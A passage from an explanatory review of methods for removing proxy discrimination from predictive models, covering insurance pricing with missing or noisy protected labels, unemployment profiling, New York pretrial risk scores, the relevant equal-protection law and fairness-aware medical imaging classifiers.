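Lindholm and colleagues didn't test proxy imputation as a pricing rule, but the portfolio's proportions are enough to compare its squared error with that of the other methods. An insurer that assigned every customer the likelier sex would treat all smokers as women and all non-smokers as men, and would be wrong for that same 27%. Its extra squared error would be about 38% above the blind model's, compared with 27% for substitution. In the invented population of two districts, guessing the group did slightly better than substitution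 because district predicted a person's group better than smoking predicts sex here.

### Fitting the model when many labels are missing

The networks above had a label for every customer. If only some customers have disclosed their sex, the insurer can fit the full model to them and drop everyone else. But the claims of unlabelled customers still contain useful information, as you can see by rewriting the substituted price as

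h*(x) = E[Y|x] + (π − p(x)) · Δ(x).

As before, π is a group's share of the population, p(x) is its share among people with features x, and Δ(x) is the group effect. The insurer can estimate the blind price E[Y|x] from all its customers, because only the correction that follows requires labels. In this portfolio, the correction multiplies the group effect by −0.35 for smokers and 0.15 for non-smokers, so at most 35% of any error in the group effect carries into the price.

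The multi-task network makes use of both kinds of customer. One part takes age and smoking status and returns two prices, one for each sex. A parallel part takes the same inputs and returns the probability that the customer is a woman. The network then averages the two prices with those probabilities as weights, which gives the blind price. During training, it adjusts itself to reduce the sum of three errors:

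- the error of the price for the customer's recorded sex, compared with the customer's claims
- the error of the predicted sex, compared with the recorded one
- the error of the blind price, compared with the customer's claims.

For a customer without a label, training skips the errors that involve the recorded sex and uses only the error of the blind price. In the invented population, the claims of all residents of district N show that 26% have the outcome. If a few labelled residents show that B makes up 60% of the district and has a risk ten points higher than A's, the risks must be 20% for A and 30% for B. Including the unlabelled residents makes the 26% more precise, which improves both estimates.

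To test the multi-task network, Lindholm and colleagues deleted between 10% and 90% of the labels at random and compared it with an ordinary network fitted only to customers whose labels remained. The two networks did about equally well when more than about half of the labels remained. With fewer labels, the multi-task network was more accurate, and its substituted prices got only slightly worse as more labels were removed. With 30% of labels left, the substituted prices were 0.30 thousandths from their true values under the multi-task network and 0.55 thousandths under the ordinary one.

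The halfway mark is a rough reading of a graph. Lindholm and colleagues put it at 60% for the full model's predictions in a 2022 version of the paper. The advantage at low label counts seems more robust. With 20% of the labels, it persisted when they made both networks smaller, which addresses the concern that the ordinary network was too large for the remaining data.

Dropping unlabelled customers is a weak baseline, though. The obvious alternative is to fill in the missing labels before fitting the model. Lindholm and colleagues reject this because it infers sex from the other features, which their pricing method is meant to prevent, and because it would then be unclear whether the prices still avoid proxy effects. But their own network also infers sex from age and smoking during training. The final price doesn't use this inference because its weights are fixed, and the same would be true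 if the insurer had filled in the labels beforehand. A direct comparison would be needed to determine which approach estimates the group prices better.

### When some customers withhold labels more often

People don't leave fields blank at random, so Lindholm and colleagues also ran a harder test. They removed 70% of labels in most of the portfolio but 80% or 90% among smokers aged 45 or under, about 80% of whom are women. Women were therefore underrepresented among the customers who still had labels. The errors below are distances from the true substituted price, in thousandths.

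| Labels missing among young smokers | Women among labelled customers | Network's estimate of women's share | Error, labelled customers only | Error, multi-task network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, as for everyone else | 44.3% | 44.3% | 0.553 | 0.304 |
| 80% | 42.4% | 45.0% | 0.815 | 0.370 |
| 90% | 40.3% | 44.9% | 0.931 | 0.375 |

In the harshest case, an insurer that counted only the labelled customers would estimate that 40.3% of its customers are women. The multi-task network estimates 44.9%, which is almost exactly right. It predicts the probability of being a woman for all 100,000 customers and averages the results, so young smokers are fully counted whether or not they gave a label.

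The wrong share explains little of the difference in accuracy. A share 4.7 points too low would by itself add only about 0.07 thousandths to the error, so most of the 0.931 must come from poor estimates of the group prices. Lindholm and colleagues likewise report that their network would still be more accurate if it used the same biased shares. When labels are missing at random, the network's estimate of the share is not clearly better than a simple count. With 10% of the labels left, the count gave 44.8% and the network 45.8%, against a true figure of 45.1%.

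The correction works because whether a label is missing depends only on age and smoking, which are both inputs to the network. Among young smokers, the few who gave a label are representative of those who didn't. This isn't true when disclosure depends on the group itself. In the earlier example, where half of group B but only a tenth of group A left the field blank in both districts, estimating B's share in each district and then averaging over all 1,000 people gives 14%, while the true share is 20%. The claims of unlabelled people might bring a network's estimate closer to 20%, but Lindholm and colleagues didn't simulate this situation.

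They suggest estimating the share separately, with a survey method that protects each respondent. In randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, chance decides whether a person's recorded answer is true, so no single answer reveals much. If answers are true with probability q and there are two groups, the recorded share of group B is

qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π),

and the researcher can solve this for the real share π. For example, if q is 90% and 26% of the answers are "B", the real share is 20%. An insurer could also compare this figure with the share among its labelled customers. A large difference would show that the labels aren't missing at random.

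### Learning from labels with deliberate errors

The same method can protect the labels that a model learns from. In the arrangement described earlier between an insurer and an outside data company, Zhang and colleagues assume that the company holds only randomized labels. Their privacy standard, local differential privacy, limits how much a recorded label can reveal by requiring that no label be more than c times as likely to be recorded for a member of one group as for a member of another. With K groups, the mechanism records the true label with probability q = c/(K − 1 + c) and otherwise picks one of the other groups at random. When c = 9, it records 90% of labels correctly with two groups but only 69% with five.

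An insurer that treated these labels as correct would lose part of the substitution's effect. Suppose that 90% of the labels in the invented population are right. In district N, people recorded as B would then have an average risk of 29.3%, and those recorded as A 21.4%, so the group effect would appear to be 7.9 points instead of ten. In S it would appear to be 3.8 points. Weighting A at 80% and B at 20% would give predictions of 23.0% in N and 10.8% in S, instead of 22% and 12%. Both are closer to the blind model's 26% and 10.7%. If the labels were pure noise, both groups in each district would get the blind model's prediction, and averaging them would have no effect.

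Zhang and colleagues correct for the errors by counting each record towards every group's model, with a positive weight for the recorded group and a negative weight for the others. The weights are

- (q + K − 2)/(Kq − 1) for the recorded group
- (q − 1)/(Kq − 1) for each other group.

With two groups and 90% correct labels, the weights are 1.125 and −0.125. In district N, the mechanism would on average record 145 people as B, of whom 42.5 have the outcome, and 105 as A, of whom 22.5 have it. The corrected number of people in B is 1.125 × 145 − 0.125 × 105 = 150, and the same calculation for cases gives 45, so the corrected risk is 30%, which is the true risk. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, minimizing the reweighted error gives the same models as minimizing the ordinary error on the true labels.

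With limited data, the large positive and negative weights magnify chance variation. Zhang and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted model's expected loss exceeds that of the best available model by at most

4ℜ + 2MW · √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here n is the number of records, M is the largest possible loss on one record, and ℜ measures how easily the chosen type of model can fit random noise. W is the sum of the weights with their minus signs removed, which for two groups equals 1/(2q − 1). Keeping the term with W constant as labels get noisier requires W² times as many records:

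| Labels recorded correctly | Weight, recorded group | Weight, other group | W | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 times |
| 90% | 1.125 | −0.125 | 1.25 | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.67 | 2.8 times |
| 70% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 2.5 | 6.3 times |

The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, but the simulation followed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues generated 5,000 policies with the same proportions of women and smokers as in the larger portfolio. Claim costs rise by 4 per year of age, by 100 for smokers and by 120 for women, with another 200 for women aged 20 to 40. Under a blind model, 30-year-old smokers would pay 576 and non-smokers 316, a difference of 260, although smoking adds only 100 to claim costs. Substitution gives 464 and 364, a difference of 100. When the researchers added noise to the labels, the estimated group prices got slightly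 worse as the share of correct labels fell from 90% to 80%, and much worse as it fell from 80% to 70%.

They present these results as graphs of the group prices and don't report the error of the final substituted price. That error should be smaller, because the substituted price depends on the group effect only through the correction (π − p)Δ. If noise makes the group effect wrong by 20 units and the blind price is accurate, a smoker's substituted price is off by 7 units and a non-smoker's by 3.

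### When nobody knows the noise rate

Sometimes the label errors come from carelessly completed forms or an outside supplier, and the noise rate is a guess. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by keeping 90% of labels correct but telling the method that the figure was 85% or 95%. Both wrong figures made the results worse, and 85% did more harm. Assuming 85% overcorrects, which exaggerates the difference between the groups, and the weights change faster as q, the assumed share of correct labels, approaches the point where labels carry no information, which is 50% for two groups. Estimating the noise rate also adds a term to the upper limit on the loss, and extra records reduce that term only if they improve the estimate.

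Their method for estimating q relies on an anchor point, a set of features that identifies the group with certainty. If everyone with those features is a woman and 90% of them have "woman" as their recorded label, then q is 90%. In practice, the method finds the highest predicted probability of a given recorded label in each of several subsets of the records and averages the results.

Many datasets have no anchor point. In the simulated portfolio, smoking is the best evidence that someone is a woman, and 20% of smokers are men. With 90% correct labels, 74% of smokers would be recorded as women (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The method would therefore tend to underestimate q, putting it near 74%, and underestimating q is more harmful than overestimating it.

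Zhang and colleagues also tried the estimator on 1,338 health-cost records from a machine-learning textbook, with sex as the noised label. It again underestimated q at all three noise levels, which harmed the results most when only 70% of labels were correct. Splitting the records into four subsets instead of two helped when 90% or 80% of labels were correct, but made the results worse at 70%. Replacing the original features with a summary a neural network had learned from the costs made the models more robust to noise. A test on 8,150 car-insurance records showed similar patterns. An insurer that can choose how to collect noisy labels should therefore set the noise rate itself and record it.

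### Other recent comparisons

Few other recent studies compare substitution with its alternatives, and the simulation by Miao and Pesenti described earlier does not. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines how using race inferred from names and addresses damages fairness audits, not how it affects prices.

*Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) comes closer. It calculates lump-sum premiums from transition rates, the rates at which insured people move from one state to another, and compares prices that use race, ignore it, or remove the proxy effect. Ignoring race narrowed the gap between racial groups' average prices but didn't close it. Removing the proxy effect made a substantial difference for Black customers and much less for those in the category "Other". A portfolio-wide average, such as the 25% above, would not show this variation between groups.

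### What simulated portfolios cannot establish

The 25% follows from numbers that the researchers chose. According to the squared-error formulas, substitution would produce no more error than blindness if women made up 45% of smokers, the same as their share of the portfolio. If all smokers were women, it would produce more than twice as much. Zhang and colleagues used the same proportions of women and smokers, so their simulation does not provide independent evidence of how strongly sex can be inferred from an insurer's data.

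The size of the group effect is also a choice, and here it is large. A non-smoking woman of 30 has 77% more expected claims than a non-smoking man of the same age. Halving the group effect at every age would cut both accuracy losses by roughly three-quarters, but the loss from substitution would still be about 25% larger than the blind model's. A simulation can therefore show that substitution loses more accuracy than the blind model, but not whether either loss would matter to a real insurer.

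Both portfolios are also simpler than real ones. Age, smoking and sex account for every systematic difference in risk. Real insurers may hold dozens of features that together predict sex much better than smoking does, while lacking others that affect risk. Both simulations also include a reasonable number of people in each combination of sex and smoking. Lindholm and colleagues point out that their network can't make up for a shortage of data, such as a portfolio with very few elderly women who smoke.

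The simulated customers don't respond to prices or decide whether to disclose their sex. Lindholm and colleagues suggest that insurers could offer a discount to customers who provide their protected information, but admit that those who accept may differ from those who refuse. How much they differ depends on the size of the discount and on what people expect the insurer to do with the information. A researcher can't study either effect in a simulation where a computer deletes the labels.

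## Tests on records from job seekers, courts and insurers

Real records let researchers measure things that a simulation has to assume, such as how closely race or sex is related to people's other features. But the records show only outcomes, such as whether a claimant used up her benefits, a defendant missed a court date, or a driver made a claim, so researchers don't know each person's true risk.

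### Ranking unemployed people for compulsory services

Pope and Sydnor tested their method on data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which American states used to identify new unemployment claimants who were likely to exhaust their benefits before finding work. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in *Unemployment Insurance* (2007) that 45 of 53 states and territories ranked claimants with a statistical model. On average, states sent 15% of the claimants they profiled to employment services.

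A high score was partly a burden, because those services were compulsory, and partly an advantage. In *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (2002), Black, Smith and colleagues report an experiment in which the programme shortened the average time on benefits by 2.2 weeks and raised later earnings by more than $1,050. Much of the effect came from people who stopped claiming benefits early. It is therefore unclear whether a group gains or loses when a model gives its members lower scores.

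Pope and Sydnor sort a model's inputs into socially acceptable ones, unacceptable ones such as race, and contentious ones such as zip code, which correlate with the unacceptable ones. A cautious agency might use only the acceptable inputs. Pope and Sydnor's method keeps some of the accuracy that would be lost by doing so, because a contentious input usually carries information about more than group membership.

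Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven (2021), in *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers*, describe a study of 989 claimants in Minnesota in which region, occupation and being non-white all helped to predict who found work. An agency that dropped region because it reveals race would also lose information about the local job market.

When a programme has limited places, the order of the scores matters more than their size. Kentucky gave each claimant a score from 1 to 20 and invited people from the top down until the money ran out. In an additive model, entering the same group value for everyone adds the same amount to every score, so the order is the same whether that value is 0.2, 0.5 or zero. The choice of reference population therefore does not affect who gets a place.

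Switching from the full model to the averaged one changes the order of the scores. Each member of the higher-risk group drops below everyone in the other group whose score was lower by less than the group effect. If many scores are close together, even a small group effect can move a claimant past many others.

The profiling models were weak to begin with. Van Landeghem and colleagues score the models' accuracy on a scale where 0 is no better than random selection and 1 is perfect. The best state models scored about 0.25 and the worst less than 0.1. If 20% of claimants exhaust their benefits, a score of 0.25 means that 40% of the top-ranked fifth do so, and the other 60% would have found work or left anyway. GAO also found that many states had not updated their models for changing economic conditions, and this could easily reduce accuracy more than averaging over race.

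Ho and Altenburger tried Pope and Sydnor's method on a harder problem, the use of consumer data to choose which restaurants to inspect for food safety. They show that this targeting can disproportionately harm Asian establishments, and that averaging may do little to fix it when the groups have distinct predictors. This resembles the "girls' college" problem described earlier. If a word appears only in reviews of Asian restaurants, a model can't separate what the word predicts from the group effect, because the data contains no other restaurants with that word.

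### Choosing which defendants to release in New York

American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. The common scores leave out race but include criminal history, which is related to race. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) propose two alternatives that use race when fitting the model but ignore a defendant's own race when scoring.

Their "colorblinding-inputs" procedure is Pope and Sydnor's method, which enters the same average race value for everyone at prediction. Their "minorities-as-whites" procedure fits the model only to white people's records and then applies it to everyone. This second procedure amounts to substitution with all the weight on one group, like assuming group A for everyone in the invented population.

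Yang and Dobbie illustrate the difference with 50 Black and 50 white defendants. In this example, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white ones have a criminal record, and 80% and 20% respectively would miss a court date. Their regression results imply the following predicted risks:

| Model | No record | Record | White average | Black average | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
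| Full | 4% white, 37% Black | 58% white, 91% Black | 20% | 80% | 58% |
| Blind | 11% | 82% | 32% | 68% | 49% |
| Colorblinding-inputs | 20% | 74% | 37% | 64% | 47% |
| Minorities-as-whites | 0% | 67% | 20% | 53% | 42% |
| No race or record | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The blind model adds 71 percentage points for a criminal record, but a record adds only 54 points once the regression accounts for race. Colorblinding-inputs also adds 54 points and is only slightly less accurate than the blind model. Minorities-as-whites predicts 37 missed court dates among the 100 defendants when 50 would occur. This underestimate doesn't matter if a court ranks defendants, but it would if the court released everyone below a fixed level of risk.

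For their test, Yang and Dobbie used records of 1.46 million arraignments (first court appearances) in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. They kept the 379,048 cases against Black and white men that continued after arraignment. Only a released defendant can miss a court date, so they fitted the models to the 264,379 cases in which the man was released before trial. Black men were the defendants in 76% of these cases. They missed a court date in 16% of their cases, compared with 10% for white men.

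The inputs were age, current charge, past convictions, past failures to appear and average income in the county of arrest. Among men with the same inputs, Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss a court date. When Yang and Dobbie left race out of the model, the weights on the other inputs changed slightly. For example, a drink-driving charge lowered the predicted risk by 7.2 points instead of 6.4, because 12% of the white men faced such a charge and only 4% of the Black men did.

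They then simulated a court that releases the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. The release rates below follow from their figures for the racial make-up of that half.

| Model | Black share of those released | Black men released | White men released | Released men who miss a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 63.6% | 41.9% | 75.3% | 8.35% |
| Blind | 69.5% | 45.8% | 63.1% | 8.38% |
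| Colorblinding-inputs | 70.4% | 46.4% | 61.3% | 8.40% |
| Minorities-as-whites | 70.3% | 46.3% | 61.5% | 8.42% |

Most of the change comes from removing race as a direct input, which the common scores already do. Removing it cuts the difference in release rates from 33 points to 17, and colorblinding-inputs lowers it further to 15. Relative to the blind model, the procedures reduce the number of Black defendants detained by about 1% here, though Yang and Dobbie write that they "substantially reduce" it. The reduction also shrinks as the court releases more people. With 70% released, colorblinding-inputs raises the Black share by 0.4 points and minorities-as-whites lowers it slightly. With 90% released, colorblinding-inputs raises it by 0.05 points and minorities-as-whites by 0.2 points.

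The choice of model barely changes how many released men miss a court date, partly because none of the models predicts this well. The full model explains 4.5% of the variation in the outcome and the blind model 4.3%. The only visible increase is at a 90% release rate, where 12.9% of released men miss a date under minorities-as-whites and 12.6% under the other models. A model fitted to white men weights several inputs differently. For example, ten more years of age lower the predicted risk by 1.2 points in that model and by 2.6 in the model for everyone.

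Yang and Dobbie also estimate that, if half of defendants across the city were released, using colorblinding-inputs instead of the blind model would free 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years and lead to 76 more missed court dates. These figures match the percentage differences multiplied by all 379,048 cases. But the percentages describe only released defendants, who would be half of that number, so the totals should be about 1,740 and 38. Since the court releases a fixed number of people, it would also release about 1,740 fewer white defendants.

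New York law at the time allowed judges setting bail to consider only the risk of flight, so failure to appear is the main outcome. When Yang and Dobbie predicted rearrest instead, they estimated that colorblinding-inputs would free 3,300 more Black defendants and that minorities-as-whites would free 7,600 more. If they calculated these totals the same way, the totals are also twice as large as they should be. The larger effect of minorities-as-whites may reflect a bigger difference between Black and white men in what predicts rearrest.

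### Race in fitting but not in scoring

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution limits how governments may treat people differently by race. Courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications, so the government must show that a classification is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Many lawyers conclude that a court's risk score can't use race at all.

Yang and Dobbie argue that this conclusion defeats its own purpose. On the reading they address, the Clause forbids treating a person differently because of race. A race-blind score still does this indirectly, through proxies, and the only way to remove the proxy effects without discarding nearly every input is to include race when fitting the model. Two defendants who differ only in race then get the same score.

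Yang and Dobbie also argue that fitting a model with race isn't the kind of classification that triggers strict scrutiny. Courts have allowed the census to ask about race and the police to use race in describing a suspect. The Supreme Court has said that drawing electoral districts with an awareness of race doesn't trigger strict scrutiny unless race overrides the legitimate criteria. Yang and Dobbie add that their procedures also fit a rival reading of the Equal Protection Clause, under which it forbids keeping a disadvantaged group down. They are more doubtful about separate cut-offs for each race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because no Black candidate would have been eligible for immediate promotion.

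The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz had earlier written that Pope and Sydnor's method "explicitly discriminates with respect to membership in a legally protected group" to prevent the effects of discrimination. Yang and Dobbie quote that description and reject it, but the precedents they cite are imperfect. The census, for example, collects information without deciding anyone's case, whereas the race data in a fitted model change the scores that judges see.

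There is also a long-standing rule against judging individuals by group statistics. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, writes that the Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected such statistics as a justification for discrimination that would otherwise be illegal. This objection is strongest against the full model, however accurate it is. Substitution is easier to defend when the model is additive, because the racial term then adds the same amount to every score. If the group effect varies with age or criminal history, a white defendant's score depends partly on how Black defendants with similar features behaved, which his lawyer could challenge.

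The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* strengthens the objections. The Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It reasoned that places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants comes at the expense of others, and that the universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure. A city that adopted colorblinding-inputs to release more Black defendants would face a similar argument, because under a fixed release rate some white defendants would no longer be released. The city could answer that the admissions programmes looked at each applicant's race, whereas its score ignores the defendant's, and that a court can measure a proxy effect. The decision didn't concern predictive models, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

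Another way to reach a similar result is to show that a fairer model would serve the user equally well. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) discusses an employer whose model includes a variable that reveals sex. If the model is just as accurate without that variable, the employer can meet its business need with less "proxy power". The article suggests that lawmakers could eventually cap permissible proxy power for cases where the alternatives are close but not identical. New York would be such a case, with a difference of 0.02 points in missed court dates. However, the test comes from the law on employment and similar decisions, where unjustified unequal effects can be unlawful even without intent, and the Equal Protection Clause has no such rule.

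The legal scholar Talia Gillis raises a more technical objection. Some machine-learning methods select their own inputs, and Gillis showed that one such method, the lasso, selects race in some samples of training data but not in others. Whether substitution has any effect then depends on chance. Yang and Dobbie suggest first removing the part of each input that race predicts, then training the model on what is left. This seems to undo their legal argument. The user has to subtract the average for a new defendant's race from that defendant's criminal history, so two defendants who differ only in race would get different scores. The subtraction also can't be done when the defendant's race is missing. Output averaging with separate models for each group avoids both problems.

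### French motor insurance

In *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) compared the averaged price with several alternatives on two French motor portfolios, with sex as the protected attribute. The larger has 100,000 liability policies, for which they modelled property damage claims. The other has 17,001 policies from 2003 and 2004. They fitted each method with both a generalized linear model, insurers' standard tool, and XGBoost, a boosted-tree method that was generally more accurate.

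These are the XGBoost results for the larger portfolio. The error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Price | Error | Women's average price as a share of men's | Needs a new customer's sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 459.10 | 74% | Yes |
| Blind model | 462.37 | 89% | No |
| Population proportions | 461.30 | 88% | No |
| Orthogonal model | 465.78 | 95% | Yes |
| Combined model | 462.71 | 94% | Yes |

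The averaged price has an error 0.5% above the full model's, and the blind price has an error 0.7% above it. In theory, the blind model should have the smaller error, but the difference is small enough that it could come from how XGBoost fitted the data. Still, averaging did no measurable harm on a real portfolio, which is reassuring. The averaged price also changed slightly less abruptly between similar customers.

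The blind and averaged prices leave almost the same gap between women and men, which suggests that the recorded features predict a driver's sex poorly. If so, the two methods should give nearly the same prices, and the portfolio is a poor test for the proxy effects that substitution is meant to remove. The remaining gap more likely comes from differences between women and men in age, driving record and other features that affect claims, which averaging does not remove. Boonen and colleagues instead attribute it to continued dependence on proxies.

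The orthogonal model, which Yang and Dobbie suggest for machine learning, comes closest to equal average prices. It subtracts from each feature the value expected for a customer of that sex. Boonen and colleagues describe it as free of gender when the insurer uses it, but their formula requires each customer's sex. So does the combined model, a neural network that merges the orthogonal model with another method, so an insurer that can't record sex could use neither model as described. For the combined model, a search procedure looks for versions in which no measure can improve without another getting worse. The researchers then choose one by giving weights of 30% each to accuracy, group fairness and similar treatment of similar customers, and 10% to a causal measure of fairness.

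Averages also don't show which drivers pay more after the change. In the larger portfolio, young women paid more under the averaged price than under the full model, and young men paid less. In the smaller portfolio, most of the redistribution was from younger to older drivers of the same sex.

Boonen and colleagues looked for signs of adverse selection, in which a price attracts customers who cost more than they pay. They sorted policyholders by the ratio of the blind price to the averaged price and checked the actual claims of those who would save most by switching. With the generalized linear model, the averaged price tended to attract customers with lower claims. With XGBoost, prices tended to attract riskier customers, but the charts supporting that finding show other methods, not the averaged price.

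The favourable result is surprising, because a rival with an accurate blind model should have the advantage. Suppose one insurer in the invented population charges for the substituted risks of 22% in district N and 12% in S, while its rival charges for the blind model's 26% and 10.7%. If everyone picks the cheaper offer, the first insurer gets all 250 residents of N, collects enough to cover 55 claims and has to pay 65. The French result therefore probably reflects errors in the fitted blind model. It also comes from sorting existing customers, who had no chance to switch. If regulators required every insurer to use the averaged price, this kind of loss would largely disappear.

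### When the records are biased

All these tests treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so a model that reproduces a bias in the records will look accurate. Averaging removes only some kinds of bias.

The New York records can't include what detained defendants would have done if released. The 264,379 cases with known outcomes involve 85% of the defendants but make up only 70% of all cases, and judges determined which cases these were by deciding whom to release. Suppose that two groups have the same recorded features, and that half of each group has a 10% risk of missing court and the other half 30%. The judge can tell the halves apart in the courtroom, but nothing in the data distinguishes them. If the judge releases everyone in group A and only the safer half of group B, the recorded risk is 20% for A and 10% for B, although the true average is 20% for both. Substitution with equal weights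 would then predict 15% for everyone, which treats the groups equally but is too low for both.

Arrest records raise a different problem, because they depend on where the police look. Suppose that 20% of people in each group and each district of the invented population commit an offence, and that the police record 80% of offenders in N but 40% in S. The recorded rates are 16% in N and 8% in S for both groups. The group effect is zero, so the full, blind and substituted predictions are all the same. They average 14% for group B and 9% for group A, because most of B lives in N. Averaging over the group label can't correct this bias, because it enters through the district.

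Yang and Dobbie offer minorities-as-whites partly as a response to biased records. If policing distorts the criminal histories and rearrests of Black people but not those of white people, a model fitted to white people's records avoids the distortion. This method wouldn't help in the example just given, where group A's records are also worse in N. Even an undistorted model predicts wrongly if the user enters a Black defendant's inflated criminal record. Yang and Dobbie say they know of no systematic correction for badly measured inputs.

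The outcome used in profiling job seekers, whether they exhaust their benefits, depends on benefit rules as well as on the search for work. Skandalis, Marinescu and Massenkoff (2023), in *Racial Inequality in the U.S. Unemployment Insurance System*, found an 18.3% gap between Black and white claimants in the benefits they were entitled to. If a smaller entitlement also means fewer weeks of payment, two people who both find work after 22 weeks can have different recorded outcomes, because a person with 20 weeks of benefits exhausts them and a person with 26 weeks does not. Where the rules vary by state or past earnings, a model would attribute part of that difference to those features, and substituting population proportions for missing demographic inputs would not change that.

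Insurers record claims, and drivers don't claim for every accident. Under the French bonus-malus system, a driver's claims history raises or lowers the premium, so some drivers have a reason to pay for small repairs themselves. If men and women with the same accidents differ in how often they claim, the full model will show a group effect in claims. That effect is a real difference for an insurer that wants to cover its costs, since it pays only for claims, but an error for a regulator who wants premiums to reflect how safely people drive.

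Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, argue that biased data are still worth using as long as they contain some signal. In their analysis, a planner who cares about equity trains the same model as one who doesn't, and addresses equity when deciding how to act on the predictions. That is harder when demographic labels are missing, because the user can't apply a different cut-off to the group whose records are distorted. A better-measured outcome helps with or without these labels, and Yang and Dobbie recommend looking for one. A missed court date is probably better measured than a rearrest, because the court records it without the police having to catch anyone.

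## Experiments on machine-learning models that lose the group label

The models tested on job seekers, defendants and drivers mostly treat the group label as one column among many. A neural network can use the label in several places and can also infer much of the same information from an image. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Metadata* that medical imaging models often go into use without the demographic data needed to audit subgroups. Almost nobody has tested substituting population proportions for the missing label in models of this kind. Researchers have instead deleted the label, guessed it, or built models that don't take it as an input, so their results are only indirect evidence about substitution.

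### A chest X-ray model that needs the label twice

Gao and colleagues designed their chest X-ray classifier, FairREAD, to use a patient's age group, sex and race twice, once as an input and once to choose the cut-off that turns a score into a diagnosis. These attributes matter medically, but a network that picks them up from the image may use them as a shortcut in place of signs of disease. FairREAD therefore removes them from the image data and adds the recorded values back:

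1. One network learns to predict the three attributes from the X-ray.
2. A second network learns to detect the disease. Its training penalizes any overlap between its own summary of the image (a list of numbers called a representation) and the first network's.
3. A third network, the adversary, tries to guess the attributes from the disease network's summary, and the disease network learns to defeat it.
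4. A small sub-network turns the recorded attributes into numbers that rescale the summary.
5. The patient's subgroup determines the cut-off for the final score.

The tests used CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. Gao and colleagues first removed some images to make disease rates differ more between groups. The table averages their results for four conditions: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia and fractures. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. The equalized-odds gap is the largest difference in error rates between subgroups.

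| Method | Treatment of demographic information | AUC | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No special treatment | 0.819 | 0.168 |
| FCRO | Removes it from the representation | 0.788 | 0.162 |
| LNTL | Removes it from the representation | 0.791 | 0.154 |
| AL | Removes it from the output | 0.820 | 0.173 |
| FairAdaBN | Keeps separate internal settings for each subgroup | 0.826 | 0.141 |
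| FairREAD | Removes it, then adds the recorded labels back | 0.839 | 0.129 |

FairREAD has the highest AUC and the smallest gap, though its share of correct diagnoses is slightly lower than that of standard training (73.6% against 74.4%). FairREAD also has a smaller gap than standard training on X-rays from a different collection. For fluid around the lungs, the gap is 0.166 against 0.304.

The May 2025 preprint reports no test with the labels missing, so these figures don't show what happens in that case. Even the standard network's gap of 0.168 depends on labels, because Gao and colleagues gave every method a separate cut-off for each subgroup. The AUCs don't depend on cut-offs, and those for standard training, FCRO, LNTL and AL come from networks that predict from the image alone. FairAdaBN and FairREAD also need the patient's labels.

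A user without labels could run FairREAD eight times, once for each combination of attributes, average the outputs weighted by each combination's share of the population, and apply a single new cut-off, but there is reason to doubt that this would beat the standard network. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, trained standard networks on CheXpert and found that another model could recover the patient's sex from their representations with an AUC of 0.98. When features predict the group that well, a blind model loses far less accuracy than substitution does. FairREAD also removes from the image the information that could make up for a missing label. The two methods in the table that remove this information from the representation and never restore it have the lowest AUCs.

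A direct test would take little work, because the CheXpert patients have recorded labels that a researcher could hide. It would compare the eight-run average with FairREAD using the true labels, FairREAD using labels guessed from the image, and a standard network with one cut-off for all patients. The error rates for each subgroup would matter most, because an average over all patients could obscure large errors in a small subgroup.

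### Hiding labels and letting people opt out

*Anchoring the Eigengap* (2026) describes a model that uses brain scans and a short text giving the patient's age and sex to distinguish Alzheimer's disease, stroke and healthy controls. With all the text present, its AUC across the three classes was 0.927. Masking age and sex for 20% of the data lowered the AUC to 0.919, and masking them for everyone lowered it to 0.910.

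The paper concludes that the model relies mainly on the scans. That seems right for stroke, where the AUC hardly changed, but the AUC for recognizing healthy controls fell from 0.879 to 0.830. Masking sex alone raised the three-class AUC to 0.936, so differences of about 0.01 may be due to chance. Overall AUCs can't show whether performance fell more for older patients than for younger ones, or more for women than for men.

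*Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) proposed systems that let people decide at prediction time whether to report group data, and that show each person how much accuracy they would gain by reporting it. In these systems, reporting a label must improve the expected accuracy for that group, and people who report nothing must do at least as well as they would under a blind model.

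Using a label can make predictions worse for some groups, as their example of 101 people shows:

| Group | People | With the outcome | Errors using the label | Errors of the blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Younger women | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Older men | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Younger men | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | 50 | 24 | 50 |

The model that uses the labels predicts that the outcome will occur for everyone except younger men. It halves the number of errors, but older women would be better off withholding their labels. If they do, and get the blind model's prediction instead, everyone gets a correct prediction.

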